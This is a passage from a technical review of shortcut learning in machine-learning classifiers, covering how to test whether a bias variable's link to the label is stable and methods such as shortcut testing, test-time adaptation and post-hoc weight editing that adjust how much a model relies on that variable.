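Studies in both fields often judge a constraint by how much it reduces a model's dependence on the bias variable, but a model that has learned nothing can pass that test. Researchers who created the bias themselves used blurred images, false labels or an attached sentence, none of which carried information worth keeping. In studies of natural links, such as age in hospital records or length in people's preferences, researchers did not know how much of the link was legitimate.

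Neither field has run a test in which a known part of the link between the bias variable and the label is legitimate and holds in both training and deployment. A small change to the medical datasets would allow one. Jones and colleagues could keep the training set with half of one group's ill patients removed and alter the test set in the same way. An image that implies a 60% probability of disease in the unaltered group would then imply only 43% in the other. A network that cannot tell the groups apart has to give both the same answer, so it would be wrong more often than right about one of them. Comparing it with an unconstrained network would directly measure how much accuracy the constraint loses.

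Researchers could test a reward model by lengthening the same answer in two ways, once with repetition and once with a step that the reader needs. A good reward model should leave the score unchanged for the repetition and raise it for the step. A model trained with an invariance penalty that treats all length alike may score the repetition correctly but fail to raise the score for the step.

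## What can be done when the link is expected to remain?

Removing a bias variable lowers accuracy while it stays linked to the label. A designer who expects the link to last can instead keep the variable and adjust how much the classifier relies on it. Either way, the designer needs to know how stable the link is.

### Comparing places and periods

Labelled data from several hospitals, shops or years give the most direct evidence of whether the link is stable. For each setting, the designer computes how common each value of B is among cases with the same label, P(B | Y), and checks whether the results match across settings. P(Y | B) is less suitable because it also changes when a label becomes rarer. Suppose 90% of dogs and 10% of cats have light fur everywhere. In a shelter where half the animals are dogs, 90% of the light-furred animals are dogs. In a shelter where a fifth of the animals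 are dogs, only 69% of the light-furred animals are dogs, although the link between species and fur has not changed.

A link that comes from local practice should differ between settings. Earlier work reviewed in *ShortKit-ML* found that scanner model can strongly predict hip-fracture labels. If this is because a hospital sends certain patients to certain machines, data from a second hospital could reveal it. Agreement between settings is weaker evidence than disagreement, because a link found in every setting could still disappear. Dermatologists in every clinic might draw scales next to suspicious lesions, and all might stop once cameras measure size automatically.

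Kaur and colleagues explain how data from several settings can also show where a link came from. If B is independent of the label, there is no link to explain. Otherwise, they apply two tests in order:

1. **Compare the labels of cases with the same value of B.** If the labels are distributed in the same way in every setting, selection created the link.
2. **If they are not, compare the inputs of cases with the same value of B and the same label.** If these inputs are distributed in the same way in every setting, the label causes B. Otherwise a common cause links them.

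The tests work when the settings differ in how common each value of B is. For example, in the dataset that includes only films with many reviews, a country that makes more horror films contributes more of them, but their ratings have the same distribution as those of horror films from other countries. The first test therefore points to selection.

In the skin lesion example, suppose doctors in one hospital draw scales more freely than doctors in another. A smaller share of the first hospital's pictures with scales then show malignant lesions, which rules out selection. Malignant lesions with scales still look the same in both hospitals, so the second test correctly concludes that the label causes B.

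When there is a common cause, the second test shows a difference. On a website where everybody writes cheerfully, a positive tone is weak evidence that a review is about a book. If readers found a positive review helpful, they are then more likely to have voted for it because it was detailed, so positive reviews that readers found helpful are more detailed there than on other sites.

The tests work only if the designer has recorded every bias variable and all the linked ones have the same kind of link. Kaur and colleagues also warn that the tests cannot distinguish the three kinds if the distribution of the signal differs between settings, for example because one hospital sees sicker patients. Labels and images then differ between hospitals for that reason alone. Scanners that leave their own marks on images would cause a similar problem by making a bias variable that the label causes appear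 to share a common cause with the label. Hospitals usually differ in both ways, so in practice the designer has to know how the data arose.

### Shortcut testing

A classifier may not benefit from the bias variable even if the variable's link to the label is stable. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) defines shortcut learning as an effect of the bias variable that makes a classifier less fair without considerably improving its performance. The user decides how much improvement counts as considerable.

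They trained networks to diagnose chest X-rays and added a second output layer that predicts the patient's age. Scaling this layer's influence on training makes the shared representation contain more information about age, or less if the scale is negative. They trained 125 networks, five at each of 25 settings. For each network, they measured diagnostic accuracy, how well a simple model could predict age from the frozen representation, and, as their measure of unfairness, how much the rates of true and false positives varied with age.

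The table shows how unfairness correlates with the error in predicting age. A negative value means that networks with more information about age were less fair.

| Task and training data | Age gap between patients with and without the condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, original data | 3.1 years | −0.22 |
| Fluid around the lungs, link strengthened | 11.2 years | −0.67 |
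| Fluid around the lungs, balanced data | close to 0 | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Acne in skin images | 18.6 years | −0.18 (not significant) |

The test gave the expected results when the researchers strengthened or removed the link. It is less convincing for the comparison with acne, where they found no clear shortcut. The correlations of −0.22 and −0.18 barely differ, even though only the first is statistically significant.

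Measuring how accurately a network predicted age would not have shown how much its performance varied with age. Among networks whose age predictions were off by about nine years, performance varied by 1.6% per decade of age after training on balanced data, and by 47% after training with a strengthened link between age and the label.

The accuracy of the 125 networks is as useful to a designer as the correlation. When the task was to detect enlarged hearts and B was race, some networks were fairer than the original one and just as accurate, so reliance on race brought no benefit. When the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, reducing the information about age made the networks slightly fairer but less accurate. The drop in accuracy shows how much information about age helps while the link lasts, but the test cannot show whether the link will last.

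Before editing any sentences, Ravuru and Srivastava run a check that takes less work. They take examples that contain a surface pattern but don't have the label it predicts. If the model outputs that label more often for these than for examples without the pattern, it may be relying on the pattern. Something else about the sentences could also explain the difference, so they still edit the pattern out to confirm that the model relies on it.

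### Updating how much the bias variable counts

If S and B are independent given the label, each contributes separate evidence, and a classifier can change the weight of one without touching the other. Bayes' rule gives

P(Y | S, B) ∝ P(S | Y) · P(B | Y) · P(Y) ∝ P(Y | S) · P(Y | B) / P(Y).

The second step uses Bayes' rule again, in the form P(S | Y) ∝ P(Y | S) / P(Y), and likewise for B. The log-odds of "dog" are the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of "cat". Dividing the expression for dogs by the one for cats and taking logarithms gives

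log-odds(dog | S, B) = log-odds(dog | S) + log-odds(dog | B) − log-odds(dog).

The last term corrects for counting the overall share of dogs twice. It is zero when cats and dogs are equally common.

In the worked example, shape is right 80% of the time, so a dog-like shape adds ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to the log-odds. Light fur adds ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 if fur matches the label 90% of the time. When the match rate changes, only the fur term has to change:

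| Match rate of fur at deployment | Log-odds from light fur | P(dog), dog-like shape and light fur | P(dog), dog-like shape and dark fur | Accuracy with updated weight | Accuracy with old weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 97% | 31% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 94% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.1 | −2.20 | 31% | 97% | 90% | 10% |

The updated classifier is always at least as accurate as the shape classifier, which is right 80% of the time, and it is more accurate when the link is strong in either direction. At a match rate of 0.8 it is no more accurate than the shape classifier, but it identifies which of its answers are doubtful.

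### Estimating the link without new labels

Labelled examples from deployment would show the new match rate directly. Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023) prove in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* that unlabelled examples can be enough. They use a classifier that relies only on the signal to label the new data, then correct for its mistakes.

Let t and e again be the shares of dogs and of cats that the classifier calls "dog". Because shape and fur are independent given the label, these shares are the same for light and dark animals. So

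P(output "dog" | light) = t · P(dog | light) + e · [1 − P(dog | light)],

and therefore

P(dog | light) = [P(output "dog" | light) − e] / (t − e).

In the worked example, t = 0.8 and e = 0.2. If the shape classifier calls 56% of the light-furred animals at deployment "dog", then (0.56 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 60% of them are dogs, so the log-odds from light fur should fall from 2.20 to 0.41. This correction requires no labels for the new photographs.

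The method also works when the signal is weak, but it needs more data. If shape were right only 55% of the time, t − e would be 0.1 instead of 0.6. Estimating a match rate of 0.9 with the same precision would then take more than 40 times as many photographs.

Eastwood and colleagues use the classifier's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers. If these probabilities are calibrated, they also give t and e without labels. The method further assumes that P(Y | S) is the same at deployment as in training, and that S and B are independent given the label. If dark-furred dogs had less dog-like shapes, for example, the method would overestimate the link and give fur too much weight.

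The researchers tested the adapted classifier on artificial data with a signal that is right 75% of the time. B matched the label in 95% and 70% of cases in the two training sets, but in only 10% at deployment. An unconstrained network scored 9.9%, an existing method for finding stable features scored 74.9%, and the adapted classifier scored 89.2%, close to the maximum of 90%. On coloured digits, the adapted classifier scored 88.1%, against about 70% for methods that use only shape. On everyday pictures in four styles, such as photographs and sketches, adaptation added only 2 to 3 points. On a set of medical images, all methods performed about equally well after careful tuning.

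In another artificial dataset, the signal also influenced B directly, which violates the independence assumption. The method still scored 88.6%. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the violation may have been weak in the test data, so this result is limited evidence that the method can work without the assumption.

A biased classifier cannot provide the labels itself. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) cites earlier work showing that spurious correlations can produce confident predictions, so keeping only the classifier's confident answers does not help. When Eastwood and colleagues retrained the unconstrained network on its own answers, its accuracy stayed at 9.9%.

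A designer who wants a classifier that uses only the signal needs training sets that differ in the strength of the link. If the link is the same everywhere, a designer with labels for the bias variable B can use the conditional constraint or balancing instead. After applying the constraint, the designer adds B back with an appropriate weight.

### Estimating the whole table of groups

Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, use labels for B in training and make a different assumption, that images of each combination of label and bias variable look the same at deployment. Only the frequencies of the combinations may change. Their network predicts Y and B together, and the adjustment is

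P′(Y, B | X) ∝ P(Y, B | X) · P′(Y, B) / P(Y, B),

where P′ again denotes deployment. Adding up the results over B gives the probability of each label.

The method estimates the unknown frequencies P′(Y, B) from unlabelled deployment images. It starts with the training frequencies and uses them to compute how likely each image is to belong to each combination of Y and B. It then averages these probabilities over all images to get new frequencies, and repeats both steps with the new frequencies until they stop changing.

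This method can handle entangled features, such as a mark that a disease leaves only in men, because pictures of ill men look the same everywhere. It also adjusts when the disease becomes more or less common. In an anti-causal task, that change alters P(Y | S), which Eastwood and colleagues assume is fixed.

Sun and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits and on chest X-rays, with sex as B for the X-rays. B matched the label about 95% of the time in both training sets. They tested the networks at 21 strengths of the link between B and the label. The unconstrained network got steadily worse as the link moved away from its training value, while networks designed to ignore B performed about equally well at every strength. The adapted network, which needed at most 512 unlabelled images at a time, did as well as these when there was no link and better when there was a link in either direction.

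Results on standard benchmarks were less consistent. On Waterbirds, where the most common group fell from 73% of the training images to 39% of the test images, adaptation raised average accuracy from 93.2% to 95.2%. On a set of online comments, the most common group grew from 55% to 65%, and the adapted network scored 85.0%, three points below the unconstrained one. Sun and colleagues think the unconstrained network had an advantage there because it learned features that suit the largest group.

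Updating the weight addresses the objection that the link may change, but not the objection that a lender or employer should not use B at all. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that rules on equal treatment may forbid its use.

### Choosing a partial constraint

The designer may have no new data, labelled or not, before deployment, and must then fix the weight of the bias variable without it. In the worked example, following the fur is better on average only if its expected match rate exceeds 0.8. A designer who cares about the worst case should follow the shape unless the lowest plausible match rate is above 0.8.

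Counting only right and wrong answers forces a choice between the two rules. If the classifier outputs probabilities and the designer judges them by cross-entropy, an intermediate weight can be best. The expected loss over several possible deployments equals the loss on a mixture of them, and in that mixture fur matches the label at the average rate. The best fixed weight is therefore the log-odds for the expected match rate. The table assumes that the link either stays at 0.9 or vanishes:

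| Chance that the link stays | Expected match rate | Best log-odds from light fur |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 75% | 0.8 | 1.39 |
| 50% | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| 0% | 0.5 | 0 |

A partial constraint is meant to produce a weight between the two extremes. To limit the worst-case loss, the designer should replace the average match rate with the lowest plausible one, as long as that rate is above 0.5. If rates in earlier collections ranged from 0.6 to 0.9, the weight is 0.41. If a rate of 0.5 is also plausible, the weight is zero, as under the full conditional constraint.

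### Why ordinary validation turns the penalty off

The penalty weight λ does not translate directly into these log-odds, so the designer has to train with several values and compare the results. Held-out data from the training collection contain the training link, so choosing λ on them favours settings where the penalty has the least effect, usually with λ close to zero. That is the right choice if the link will keep its full strength and only accuracy matters, but not if the link may weaken.

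Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, measured how misleading such a comparison can be. Their models predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they compare, so stretching the scale of the values unevenly does not affect which one does better, but it changes many of the features the models use.

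| Features | R² on original problems | R² on stretched problems |
|---|---|---|
| All standard features | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Only standard features that stretching leaves unchanged | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Features computed from ranks | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Validation on the original problems would select the first model, which does worst on the stretched ones. Adding stretched problems to the training data made models more robust, but lowered R², the share of the variation that a model explains, by up to 0.31 on the original problems.

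A designer with labels for B can reweight the validation data to resemble the expected deployment. To lower the match rate from 0.9 to 0.8, the designer gives each exception a weight of 0.2/0.1 = 2 and every other example a weight of 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89, then chooses the λ with the lowest weighted loss. Applying the same weights to the training data would partially balance it and might make a penalty unnecessary. Both approaches need enough exceptions to reweight and assume that the examples in each group look the same at deployment as they do in the existing data.

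### Adjusting reliance after training

Recent methods let the user change a model's reliance on B after the model is finished. *FiLoRA* (Chung, Han and colleagues, 2026) does this with written instructions. It freezes a model that handles text, images or sound and adds small groups of trainable weights, each for one type of evidence, such as a film's plot or the look of its poster. The instruction sets a gate between 0 and 1 for each group.

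When the model was told to focus on relevant evidence, its predictions were 2.59 times as sensitive to the gates for that evidence as to the gates for shortcuts. The ratio was 1.14 with a neutral instruction and 0.45 when the model was told to ignore the relevant evidence. To teach the model this behaviour, the researchers needed a second set of labels that followed the shortcut. The ratios measure sensitivity to the gates, not accuracy, so a designer cannot tell from these ratios which instruction would suit a link of a given strength.

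Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, change one weight per class in the last layer. They copy the network and retrain the copy's last layer to recognise B, which shows which connection matters most for B. In the original network, they replace that connection's weight w by

(1 − r) · w − r · (N − w² + 1) / w,

where N is the sum of the squares of all the weights that lead to the same output. At r = 0 nothing changes, and at r = 1 the new decision boundary is perpendicular to the old one. Values in between remove part of the reliance.

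| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 75.3% | 93.2% |
| CelebA | 48.8% | 84.9% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 62.1% | 78.3% |

On CelebA, the edit lowered average accuracy from 95.9% to 90.3%, a loss that a designer would face for as long as gender and hair colour stay linked. The best r was 13% on Waterbirds and 65% on CelebA. With larger values, a different group became the worst-performing one. The edit also works less well when features overlap. In a test on handwritten digits, it could not cleanly remove the digit 3, probably because 3 shares so many features with 8.

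Hakemi and colleagues say their method needs no group labels, but they choose r by checking accuracy in the worst group, which requires knowing the groups. A designer who has these labels and expects the link to persist could instead choose the r with the lowest loss on validation data reweighted to the expected match rate. Trying another r takes one edit and no retraining, so the designer could choose again whenever new data change the expected rate.
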